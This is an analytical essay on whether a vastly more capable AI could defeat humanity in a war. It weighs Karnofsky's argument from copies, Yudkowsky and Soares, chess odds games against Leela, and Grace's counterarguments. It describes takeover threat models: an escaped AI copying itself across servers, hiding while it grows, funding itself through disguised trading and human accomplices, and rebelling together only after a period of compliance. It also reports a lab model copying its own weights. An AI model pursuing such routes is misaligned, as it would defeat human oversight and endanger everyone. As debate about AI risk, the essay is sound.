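# Could a Vastly More Capable AI Win a War Against Humanity Outright?

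## The claim and its premises

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence hold that humanity would have no chance in a war against a far more capable AI. They argue that the AI would plan faster than any general staff, have weapons that rarely miss, and be able to break into the computers that run armies, power grids and water supplies. People would lose quickly, with almost no losses on the AI's side, so it would look more like an extermination than a war. Most of the debate about AI and human survival is about why an AI would attack people, but this claim concerns only who would win.

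The claim concerns an AI that does not exist, usually called a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. It also assumes that this AI is hostile and that its many copies act together. Holden Karnofsky made both assumptions explicit in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He asked readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and then worked out what would follow.

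The chance that an AI destroys humanity by force is the chance that a hostile and united AI arises and attacks, multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. The claim is only about whether the attack would succeed, so someone can accept it while thinking hostile AI very unlikely, or reject it while expecting hostile AI. The chance of success is disputed. A reviewer in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, counted it among three questions that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares leave unsettled in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known book on the pessimists' side.

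### What counts as losing

Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Extermination goes further and means killing everyone or nearly everyone, so a human population living under guard would be defeated but not exterminated.

Loss of control is a broader idea than defeat in war. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This can happen without violence, and the report distinguishes a passive kind in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control of the world against human will, can also happen with or without force. A rogue AI is any AI system acting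 outside the control of its developers and operators, which could be as small as one program running on a stolen server.

Public discussion often doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that people who give a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Two people who both say 20% may therefore be estimating the chances of different outcomes.

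In a one-sided war, one side can destroy the other while suffering losses too small to affect the result. The term describes the course of the fighting and leaves open what happens to the losers. One common measure is the exchange ratio, the enemy's losses divided by one's own, but a high ratio doesn't by itself make a war one-sided. If a force of a million machines destroys a hundred opponents for each machine it loses, it runs out after a hundred million opponents, and there are about eight billion people. Most of them would not be fighting, but the example shows why the size of the force and the rate at which it can build replacements matter as much as its skill.

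Whether an AI could win is also a separate question from whether it would want to kill people. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* says an AI would have many easy ways to eliminate humanity, but that even a fairly dim one would probably prefer to keep people as its workers.

### The six premises

The argument for an outright AI victory has three premises that its supporters tend to state and three that they tend to leave out.

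1. Speed: the AI thinks far faster than people do. A speed advantage means thinking the same thoughts in less time, which is separate from thinking better ones.
2. Aim: its weapons almost never miss.
3. Hacking: it can break into nearly any computer that people depend on, military or civilian.
4. Supply: it has hard power (weapons, soldiers or robots, and control of territory), and it can repair and replace what it loses.
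5. Finding: it knows where its targets are.
6. No rival: people have no comparable AI on their side.

The three possible conclusions do not all depend on the same premises.

| Premise | Defeat | One-sided war | Extermination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Not needed if the AIs are numerous enough | Needed, or people have time to adapt | Not needed |
| Aim | Not needed | Needed if the fighting is with guns and missiles | Not needed |
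| Hacking | One route among several | Needed, or human forces stay in working order | Not needed |
| Supply | Needed | Needed | Needed, and eventually without human labour |
| Finding | Needed for armies and industry | Needed for armies and industry | Needed for everybody, unless the weapon spreads by itself |
| No rival | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The premises that supporters state would make a war one-sided, but humanity could lose even if they don't hold. Karnofsky argued that AIs no cleverer than people could win through sheer numbers, since the computers that trained the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it. His argument doesn't involve marksmanship, and he treats hacking as useful to the AIs, along with recruiting human allies and making money. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical arguments by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini,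 also lists numbers as a source of AI power separate from superior ability. It adds that people may simply hand power over, for instance by letting AI fly military drones.

Better aim helps only against targets that have been located. The gains from it are also limited, since a gun that already hits eight times in ten can get at most 25% more hits from perfect aim. The room for improvement above the human level before performance reaches such a limit is called headroom, and how much of it exists in war is one of the main points on which the two sides disagree. Aim clearly has a limit, but it is much harder to say whether strategy has one that matters.

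Supply is the easiest premise to overlook. An AI that starts as software in someone else's data centre has no army, so it must build one, hack into one, or persuade people to hand one over. Exterminating humanity requires more than defeating it. If everyone who runs the power stations and chip factories is dead, the AI has to run them itself, an ability known as self-sufficiency. An AI that defeated humanity without exterminating it could keep the engineers working under threat.

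Many companies and governments will have advanced AI, so rival systems on the human side might hold a hostile one in check. Karnofsky answers this "balance of power" objection by arguing that if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. His answer is sound under that condition, but the condition is his starting assumption that the copies act together, now extended to the AIs of competing owners. If they don't act together, the war is no longer between humanity and AI, and the premises about speed, aim and hacking apply to both sides.

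### Where the claim comes from

An older version of the argument relies on intelligence in general. Karnofsky traces what he calls the standard case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI improves its own design, hacks software across the world, makes plans that people could not think of, and develops weapons that are quick and cheap to build and overpower human militaries. This version already includes hacking and better planning, but not faster planning or perfect aim.

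The comparisons now quoted most often come from an article Yudkowsky published in TIME on 29 March 2023, after two decades of writing about AI risk. He expected humanity to suffer "a total loss" against a hostile superhuman intelligence, and compared the conflict to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a leading chess program; the 11th century fighting the 21st; and *Australopithecus*, an ape-like forerunner of humans, fighting *Homo sapiens*. He also gave the most extreme version of the speed premise, asking readers to imagine an alien civilisation thinking at millions of times human speed. At a million times human speed, an AI would do nearly two years of thinking in one minute.

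Each picture shows a different advantage. In the chess game, both sides have equal pieces and see the whole board, so they differ only in skill, and it is possible to play far better than a child. The 11th century would lose mainly because of the 21st century's weapons and industry, not because its generals were stupid. The gap with *Australopithecus* is in the brain itself, though *Homo sapiens* would also bring tools and organisation built up over many generations. In all three, the stronger side already has its pieces, factories or hands. The pictures illustrate what happens once the supply premise holds, but they are not evidence for it. Yudkowsky briefly addresses supply in the same article, where he expects the AI to get out of its computers by having human laboratories make things for it.

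AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, makes a similar comparison, arguing that humans would beat the world's chimpanzees even at equal numbers. Its writers explain that nobody can predict which moves a chess grandmaster will use to win, only that the grandmaster will find better ones. Unusually, they acknowledge that this kind of reasoning works only where there is a large and complex space of strategies to search, though they think the real world easily qualifies. They also give the boldest version of the hacking premise, in which an AI has more ability than thousands of the most talented human hackers working for millennia.

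The premise about aim comes from people who study weapons. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, described to BBC Science Focus a simulated dogfight that an AI pilot won with split-second, highly precise gunfire. Asked about a war declared by an AI, he laughed and asked whether chimpanzees could win a war against humans. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that makes a podcast, that armies are divided into battalions and smaller units largely because no commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers directly, whereas a swarm of robots could coordinate its behaviour perfectly. Big Think's *Hyperwar* adds the premise about finding targets, forecasting that AI can take in so much information that military forces will struggle to hide and will have to rely more on camouflage and decoys. That forecast is about wars between human armies that both use AI, so applying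 it to a war against AI is a further step.

In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), published in a military journal, Ben Zweibelson argues that only humans have so far conceived and waged war, and that a superintelligent machine might conceive of a kind of war that people cannot imagine.

The bluntest prediction of extermination is in Quillette's *The Apocalyptic Threat from Artificial Intelligence Isn't Science Fiction* (2020), which is older than any of these sources except Bostrom's. It says that "the most likely outcome of creating artificial superintelligence is our extermination", and that the AI could release engineered diseases instead of hunting people down one by one. The prediction therefore depends little on the AI fighting with greater speed or better aim. Yudkowsky's prediction in TIME that everyone would die does not depend on aim either.

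None of these articles and essays presents speed, aim and hacking together as the premises of a single argument. The three-premise version combines speed from Yudkowsky, aim from Scharre, and hacking from Bostrom, Karnofsky and AISafety.info. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to treating the question in full. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a chapter called "We'd Lose", and *Resources for Chapter 6* on its website lists among the book's topics how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer. Combining the premises does not in itself weaken the argument, but they come from people who were answering different questions, and evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

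### What AI could do in late 2026

Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to bring about a loss of control. They say it would require those capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system access and opportunity. The claim about war assumes the propensity, so only the other two are in question.

The capabilities Bengio and colleagues have in mind include long-term planning, deception, evading oversight and continuing to run when people try to shut the system down. Researchers had seen early forms of several of these in laboratories. In one study, researchers presented a model with code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as its own, and it copied them to new servers when it had the chance. But the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed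 to rent computing power, and lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues stress that a real loss of control would require combining many such abilities over long periods outside the laboratory.

They drew on evidence published before December 2025, and part of it is now out of date. At that time AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. The best public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, though METR requires a model to succeed only half the time, a looser standard than "reliably". AI models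 have also become better at hacking. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders.

In September 2026 the Axios journalists still answered "We're not there yet" to the question of whether doomsday was possible. They cited Bengio and colleagues in support, so their answer partly repeats that earlier judgement and is not a new one based on 2026 evidence. They wrote that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. They also noted recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. The METR and AI Security Institute results bear on the planning and hacking parts of that list. They provide little evidence about supply, because a model that can do a day's programming unaided still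 runs in a data centre that people power, maintain and can switch off.

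## The case that a vastly more capable AI would win outright

People who expect an AI to win a war against humanity seldom claim to know how. Some expect it to win because it would think better than people and find plans that nobody on the human side had considered. Others think it wouldn't need to be smarter than people, because an AI no cleverer than a good engineer could run as hundreds of millions of copies. An objection to one of these arguments often doesn't apply to the other.

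### Better thinking

AISafety.info defines intelligence as any trait that goes into making effective decisions, which is much broader than skill at puzzles. It argues that intelligence in this sense gives power over others. Its main evidence is that chimpanzees would lose a war against people despite being physically stronger.

The comparison shows that physical strength need not decide a conflict between species, but it is less clear what it shows about intelligence on its own. An unarmed person would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee. People would win a war against chimpanzees because they would bring rifles, trucks and radios, which took thousands of years of shared work to develop. The researcher Katja Grace argues on roughly these grounds that human power does not come from individual intelligence. However, chimpanzees have had as much time and have accumulated almost nothing,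 so intelligence must be part of the explanation. A new AI would also not have to repeat that history, since it learns from what people have already written down. Still, as in Yudkowsky's comparisons, the more intelligent side already has the weapons, whereas people would have them at the start of a war with an AI.

Pessimists usually answer that nobody can know in advance how the AI would win, just as a beginner can't know which moves a grandmaster will win with. AISafety.info adds that anyone who could reliably predict the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the world's strongest chess player, would play as well as he does. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the chess program Stockfish. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they call the details of the future "hard calls" and its overall direction an "easy call". They apply the point to weapons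 with the example of an Aztec warrior facing a Spanish gun, which I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* quotes as "a stick where they point it at you and you die". The warrior could not have anticipated the gun because he did not know that such a thing was possible.

This is a good answer to the objection that a forecast of defeat is worthless without a plan of attack. It is not a reason to think that a winning plan exists. Everyone trusts the forecast about Carlsen because he has a long record against other players, and because differences in chess ratings predict results well. No AI has fought humanity, so the forecast about the war has to rest on a general claim, that the more intelligent side wins wherever it has enough options to choose from. The Aztec example also has the same weakness as the chimpanzees, since the Spaniards arrived with their guns already made. (It has a feature that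 helps the pessimists too: the Spaniards won with the help of local peoples who resented Aztec rule, and an AI might also find human allies.)

A genius cannot beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child can learn every correct reply. The real world offers far more options, and AISafety.info lists some that an AI could use: making money on financial markets, persuading people by paying them or modelling their psychology, breaking into devices, installing copies of itself or smaller AIs that serve it, inventing weapons, and combining several of these. As evidence that an AI could get rich without a body, it cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without needing a physical presence. AI Frontiers gives a more direct example from the book, a language model with an account on X that asked its audience for money to hire a server and now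 holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

These examples show that there are many things to try, but not that some combination of them would beat an opponent who holds nearly all the world's armies and factories. The argument works only if the less capable side's starting advantage isn't too large for any amount of skill to overcome, and AISafety.info doesn't discuss this condition.

Part of the reason may be that the pessimists expect the gap in skill to be enormous. *The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, argues that AI has no reason to stop near the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and could beat every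 human player after three days, without seeing any human games. *The Problem* adds that the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, because a wider one would have made walking harder, whereas engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI expects the resulting systems to exceed people in military ability along with everything else.

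The same researchers use the chess engine Stockfish to illustrate the opponent they have in mind. It always plays to win but is completely flexible about the means, and if the other player blocks one plan, it immediately finds another that takes the obstacle into account. If an AI fought this way, stopping any particular attack, however cleverly, would not bring people much closer to victory. Go and chess show how far skill can rise above the human level, but not how much that skill helps a side that starts far behind.

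### Chess against an engine that starts without a piece

Chess players have long used odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one of their pieces, to test whether greater skill can overcome a material disadvantage. With equal pieces, a human playing the chess engine Stockfish would almost always lose. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a web forum post by a chess player, puts Stockfish's rating at 3,700, over 800 points above the highest that any human has reached. On chess's Elo scale, this means that Magnus Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in a hundred games.

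The best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself. Several of its developers began preparing versions for odds games about three years ago. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes the early results. In March 2024, an ordinary version of the engine with some changed settings played without a knight and lost clearly to the grandmaster David Navara. The developers then trained a network specifically for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that it beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by a wide margin. In December 2024, again playing without a knight, it beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's.

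Most of these games were fast, which favours the computer. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former US champion aged 60, played eight slow games against Leela and won by one point. He had an hour plus 30 seconds for each move, while Leela replied almost instantly. According to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, Benjamin won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which chess engines have long handled badly. Leela then won a game after he miscalculated, and he protected his lead by accepting draws even in games where he was ahead.

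Even the strongest players have lost fast matches to Leela despite larger handicaps. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost heavily at knight odds. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, adds that Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook and was surprised to lose again. But Nakamura drew a match against a version without its queen, in games of about a minute each. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds project, also ran a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. The first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games would win $300. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters and nine international masters (the title below grandmaster) tried the version of the challenge with slightly more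 time, and only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead.

The slow games with the largest handicap took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Seventeen players, from strong amateurs to international masters, played for prize money against Leela, which started without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results. Scores in the table count a draw as half a point, and the times leave out the seconds that players gain with each move.

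| Date | Opponent | Leela's handicap | Human's time per game | Score (Leela first) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Minutes | 3–7 | Leela Chess Zero |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes | 15–3 | Leela Chess Zero |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Minutes | 9.5–4.5 | Leela Chess Zero |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes | 3.5–4.5 | VnExpress |
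| Spring 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Minutes | 14–2 | The Spectator |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 | Kaufman |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes | 22–9 | Leela Chess Zero |
| Early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, for a knight | 3 minutes | 14–20 | Leela Chess Zero |

These results support the pessimists more than most chess players would have guessed. According to the Jerusalem report, everyone thought it obvious for decades that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. Leela won most of those games while playing up to 12 of them at once on a single graphics card. The organisers also scored the humans' accuracy as a percentage by comparing each move with an engine's choice. Nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%. They mostly lost by overlooking something in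 a position that Leela had kept as complicated as possible, not by making an obvious blunder.

The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that when Leela plays odds games, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping tension, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position to get chances. Kaufman explains that Leela avoids exchanging pieces because a side that is behind by 9 to 8 is better off than one that is behind by 5 to 4. The military equivalent would be a weaker force that refuses open battle and looks for confusion. If the analogy holds, an AI that was short of weapons wouldn't start with a frontal war. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, has described routes to takeover in which open fighting comes late or never.

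The pace of the game also matters a great deal. Leela Chess Zero compares fast games against elite players with the slow games in Jerusalem and estimates that slow play lowers the engine's performance by about 600 rating points at rook odds. It estimates that in slow games the engine would break even without a rook against a player rated about 2,400 (an international master), and without a knight against one rated about 2,600 (a strong grandmaster). So a finite amount of extra skill can make up for a missing piece. If engine and human ratings are treated as a single scale, which is only roughly right, an engine rated about 3,600 that breaks even with a 2,400 player needs an advantage of about 1,200 points to make up for the missing rook.

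But the handicaps are smaller than they sound. By the conventional values (pawn 1, knight and bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king. Without a rook the engine still has 34, or 87% of what its opponent has, and without the queen it has 30, or 77%. Nobody has shown that an engine can win with a tenth of its opponent's pieces, and with a bare king it can't win at all. An AI with no weapons of its own looks much more like the bare king than like Leela without a rook. The odds games support the claim that a far better planner could overcome a moderate disadvantage, but not that it could overcome any disadvantage.

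The pessimists can answer that material works differently in the real world. Chess pieces never change sides, whereas an AI could hack a drone, hire a factory or persuade a general. This difference helps their case, but their argument then depends on how easily an AI could take control of other people's weapons, and chess provides no evidence about that.

Other differences help the humans. In chess, unlike in war, both players can see the whole board and know all the rules. Leela had played about 2.5 billion games against itself by June 2024, according to VnExpress, and it began to beat grandmasters while playing without a knight only after its developers had trained it for that exact handicap. An AI could rehearse a war against humanity only in simulations, and it would struggle to know where they were wrong. People would get no practice either, and practice seems to matter for them too.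 Xiong lost on his first day and said that many earlier games against the version without a queen had helped him.

The Leela Chess Zero project reports that participants in the queen-for-knight odds challenge found it fairly easy to draw, because the engine usually allows the moves to repeat when it is still far behind. A draw did not count toward the prize, but it might be enough for humanity, since people who survive with their own governments and armies have not lost. However, no rule ends a war at a stalemate, and an AI that grew stronger during one could try again later.

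### Winning without being better at everything

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, written by a chess player, argues that the common hope that AI will keep some weakness people can exploit is mostly mistaken. Its example is a type of chess position called a fortress, in which the side with fewer pieces blocks every route the enemy's pieces could use to get in, then just moves its king back and forth. A beginner can see that nobody will ever win. Stockfish, which relies heavily on searching through long sequences of moves, may judge that the side with more pieces is winning until its search reaches the point where the rules declare a draw. Stockfish therefore understands some positions less well than some beginners do, but it still beats every human alive. The author likewise expects that an AI with a few embarrassing gaps could be "pretty capable of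 taking over the world".

The Spectator gives the example of an April 2025 game between two chess engines, in which Stockfish rated its position against Leela as almost certainly winning. Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress and drew after 132 moves. Stockfish went on to win the match.

The argument is right that an AI could be superior in a conflict without being superior at every task, so a gap in its abilities isn't enough to dismiss its chances. But a gap matters if the opponent can steer the conflict towards it, as Benjamin did with his closed positions. People would have to know where the AI's gaps were and be able to force it to fight there. Chess players have had decades to learn the weaknesses of engines, while a new AI's opponents might have very little time. Commenters on the forum post also pointed out that engine developers could probably fix the fortress problem if they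 thought it worth the trouble.

### Greater numbers

Karnofsky's argument on Cold Takes avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require the AI to be better than people at anything. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do, at about the same level. The company that trained it could run many copies, because training it takes far more computing power than running it.

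His calculation uses estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, which tries to work out how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The rest is division:

- 10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds of running time.
- A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so 10^16 seconds is about 320 million years.

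Karnofsky rounds this to 300 million years of work by one copy, or several hundred million copies working for a year each. He says that many copies would be over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion.

The figure of a year is a way of expressing the total, and the copies could finish sooner. If the original training took 100 days, the same computers could do the same number of operations in another 100 days by running more than a billion copies at once, provided they had enough memory. He also notes that the company could run fewer but larger copies, or more but smaller ones, and assumes that their total output would be at least as high.

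The number of copies rises in proportion to the computing power used for training and falls in proportion to the computing power needed to run each copy. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Changing only that figure to the central estimate would give about 30 million copies, still more than ten times the US armed forces. If training also took only a hundredth of the computing power he assumes, there would be 300,000, and the argument would look quite different. He chose his figures to match the arrival of human-level AI around 2036, and says that the report's central assumptions taken together, which imply a later date and a larger training run, would give more copies. His training figure is also ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036, so the date is more doubtful than the number of copies.

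He treats several hundred million copies as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and they could research how to run AI more efficiently, so that the same computers could run more copies. The added copies would then do more of both. He thinks this could quickly lead to billions of AIs, many with the skills of highly paid scientists, engineers or traders, and to a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

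Comparing the number of AI copies with the headcount of the US armed forces makes the AIs look more like an army than they are, because the copies can't occupy a town as soldiers can. Their labour is mental, and how much military power it yields depends on things that don't multiply along with the software. Three hundred million weapons designers sharing the world's existing laboratories and workshops would spend much of their time waiting for results. Karnofsky asks readers to picture a large and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. That would be alarming, but people on another planet would have their own power supply, while these AIs run on servers that humans can switch off. Karnofsky expects, though, that a large population of AIs would find some way to make servers safe from shutdown.

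The argument also depends on the copies turning on people together, before anyone has stopped them. He answers the objection that there would be warning signs by saying that civil wars and revolutions have them too. A rebellious population mostly avoids hopeless, isolated attacks, then goes quickly from peace to fighting when it sees a chance to win together. Until then, the AIs in his scenario mostly do the work people give them, and people keep making more copies because the work is profitable.

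Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI would have an advantage in numbers as well as in thinking. In the fictional story in their book, AI Frontiers reports, even an AI about as able as a "moderately genius human" would outcompete humanity. It could copy itself almost instantly, whereas a human adult takes about 20 years to produce. The copies would all pursue the same goal, think faster than people and never need a break. This suggests a military advantage that Karnofsky's headcount leaves out. An AI that lost one machine would still have the same mind on all the others, so it wouldn't lose experience the way an army does when it loses an experienced officer.

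Karnofsky thinks that running only a few human-level AIs as a precaution, and keeping most of the world's computers for other work, might make things worse in one respect. The fewer AIs the world runs, the more computing power a single escaped AI could expand into and the less competition it would have, a situation he describes with Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The escaped AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a handful of people to rent more, and pay for them through trading that looked like an ordinary finance business. In this version the AI starts with neither numbers nor superior intelligence, so its success depends on whether it can stay hidden while it grows.

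## The case that humans could hold their own

The escaped AI in Karnofsky's scenario would be hiding in a world of eight billion people who own the weapons, the factories and, by that time, a great many AIs. Critics who think people could hold out say that pessimists tend to underestimate the AI's opponent by imagining one clever person, or humanity as it is today. In a real war, they argue, the AI would face a whole society that had been learning and arming itself with the same technology.

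### Where human power comes from

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an average person in 21st-century America, can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Most of what Bob has came from the intelligence of other people, who passed on what they learned. He also benefits from banks, the internet and a huge number of people to cooperate with. Grace therefore thinks that an AI merely as smart as a person, with only its own intelligence to rely on, would get about as far as Alice did.

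Grace applies the same reasoning to weapons. About 100,000 people worked for several years on the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had an almost mythical reputation for cleverness. Grace reckons that anyone who expects an AI somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a project like that is off by a factor of about 100,000. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that the scientists also needed a government to enrich the uranium. Their discoveries helped to win the war, but Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge.

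This is a good reason to doubt that one moderately superhuman AI could quickly out-invent everybody else. It is a much weaker objection to Karnofsky's argument from numbers, since 300 million copies would equal the headcount of 3,000 Manhattan Projects. Grace accepts that quantity matters. She thinks AIs that together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, and AIs that amounted to a million modern civilisations probably could. She objects that the usual argument for AI risk doesn't address where the first advanced AIs would fall between these two. Karnofsky's estimate is an attempt to answer that, though Grace would count only the labour the AIs managed to divert from their assigned work to seizing power.

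Grace's best guess, which weakens her case considerably, is that AI systems would easily do better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating with one another. If so, AIs would have the advantage in both of the things that made humans powerful. Her remaining argument is that a person's power depends on whether others employ, pay, listen to and legally protect them, and that people could refuse to do any of this for AIs. AIs' owners would also keep whatever the AIs earned. These restrictions would slow an AI that was gaining influence openly, but they would do less to stop one that stole money or worked through human accomplices.

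Grace sees little evidence that intelligence wins out over other advantages. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn, very roughly, $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far from dominance. Grace thinks people differ enough in intelligence for this comparison to be informative, and points out that about 2,000 rating points separate the best human chess players from the worst, a gap that may be as large as the one between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

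A stronger objection is that laws stop clever people from taking what others own, and a hostile AI would ignore those laws. But the laws work because the people who enforce them are together stronger than any one genius. An AI would have to be stronger than all of them combined, and Grace's examples suggest that being cleverer than each of them isn't enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that understanding and acting are separate capacities, so the definition assumes the conclusion. The objection is fair, but a pessimist can drop the definition and argue directly that a good enough planner would find ways to act. The pessimist then has to show how the planner would obtain the means.

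### People with AI tools

A person playing against a chess engine can run their own copy of it and play the moves it recommends. Understanding AI's reviewer says they would then win about half the time, and thinks the same applies to a rogue AI. On this view, the outcome depends on how much smarter the best AI is than people advised by the second-best one. Grace had already made a similar point about art. An AI agent that made pictures would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator.

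How much an AI adviser could help humans depends heavily on the quality of its advice, as chess ratings illustrate. Under the Elo formula, a player who copies an engine rated 100 points below the opponent's would score about 36%, and a 400-point gap would reduce that to about 9%. Copying also works only if the human obeys the engine. A general who carried out every recommendation of an AI would have put it in command, so people would need an adviser that was both nearly as good as the enemy and trustworthy.

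Grace thinks an AI agent would still have some advantages over a person with an AI tool. Some abilities might not be available as tools. An agent would know its final goal, so it could fit every step of the work to it. Using one's own abilities is also quicker and smoother than using a tool, which matters most in short, fast tasks. Someone good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but has little advantage in a single large financial decision, because anyone can use a calculator for that. Grace expects people with tools to keep up on large, slow projects such as scientific research, and agents to do substantially better in fast-changing strategic situations. In a war, AI tools would therefore help people more with designing weapons and preparing defences than with fighting.

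Her point about headroom is also less reassuring for war than for other activities. She lists tasks on which AI may never do much better than people. She suggests that forks are already 95% as good as they can be, and that the weather is so chaotic that an AI probably couldn't forecast it much further ahead than people can. Understanding AI's reviewer thinks battles and elections are likewise too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict and control. He accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of inconsistency. They say people can't control AI because engineers grow it instead of designing it, yet expect an AI to redesign living things, which also grow, within weeks.

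But to win a battle, a commander only has to predict it better than the enemy does. Grace herself thinks AI probably has a lot of room to exceed humans at competitive tasks and at tasks limited mainly by thinking time. So her argument about headroom is reassuring about war only if people can improve too, by using AI of their own.

### The bullseye argument

Some sceptics argue that only a small fraction of possible AIs could conquer the world, and that even a very clever one would probably not be among them. The world already has eight billion general intelligences, and none of them could conquer it alone. A successful conqueror would need to be close to the best at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering, research and running large organisations, all at once.

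A rough calculation shows why it sounds so unlikely that one person could excel in five fields at once. If the fields are independent, the chance that a person is in the top 0.1% in all five is one in 10^15. Among eight billion people, the expected number of such people is 0.000008.

The calculation fails if the fields aren't independent, and in AI they don't seem to be. OpenAI's GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything GPT-3 did imperfectly. A larger model trained on more data often improves at both negotiation and programming, whereas a person who spends ten years learning to negotiate doesn't become a better programmer. Companies also want AIs that can plan, manage and negotiate, so they will train many of the abilities a conqueror would need without intending to produce one.

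Sceptics reply that the best triathletes don't usually hold the records in swimming, cycling or running, and that a relay team of three specialists would beat any of them. If AI works the same way, a general-purpose rogue AI would face specialised AIs that were better than it in each field. That may be so, but people's safety would then depend on having specialised AIs on their side, rather than on an all-round genius being improbable. Hostile specialised AIs could also work together to do what no single AI could.

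### When both sides improve

Critics of Grace's essay concede that an AI slightly better than the best person might not be dangerous, but they argue that companies will keep building better ones because the work people want done keeps getting harder. For any fixed state of the world, some level of capability would be enough to overpower it.

The capability an AI would need to win a war against humanity rises as defences improve. Better weapons have made individual soldiers far more dangerous over the centuries. In the 16th century, 168 Spaniards began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and a much smaller modern force could probably have beaten the same opponents. But no soldier today is close to being able to conquer the world, because other soldiers have modern weapons too. The outcome of a war with AI would likewise depend on whether the strongest hostile AI improves faster than everything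 that could resist it.

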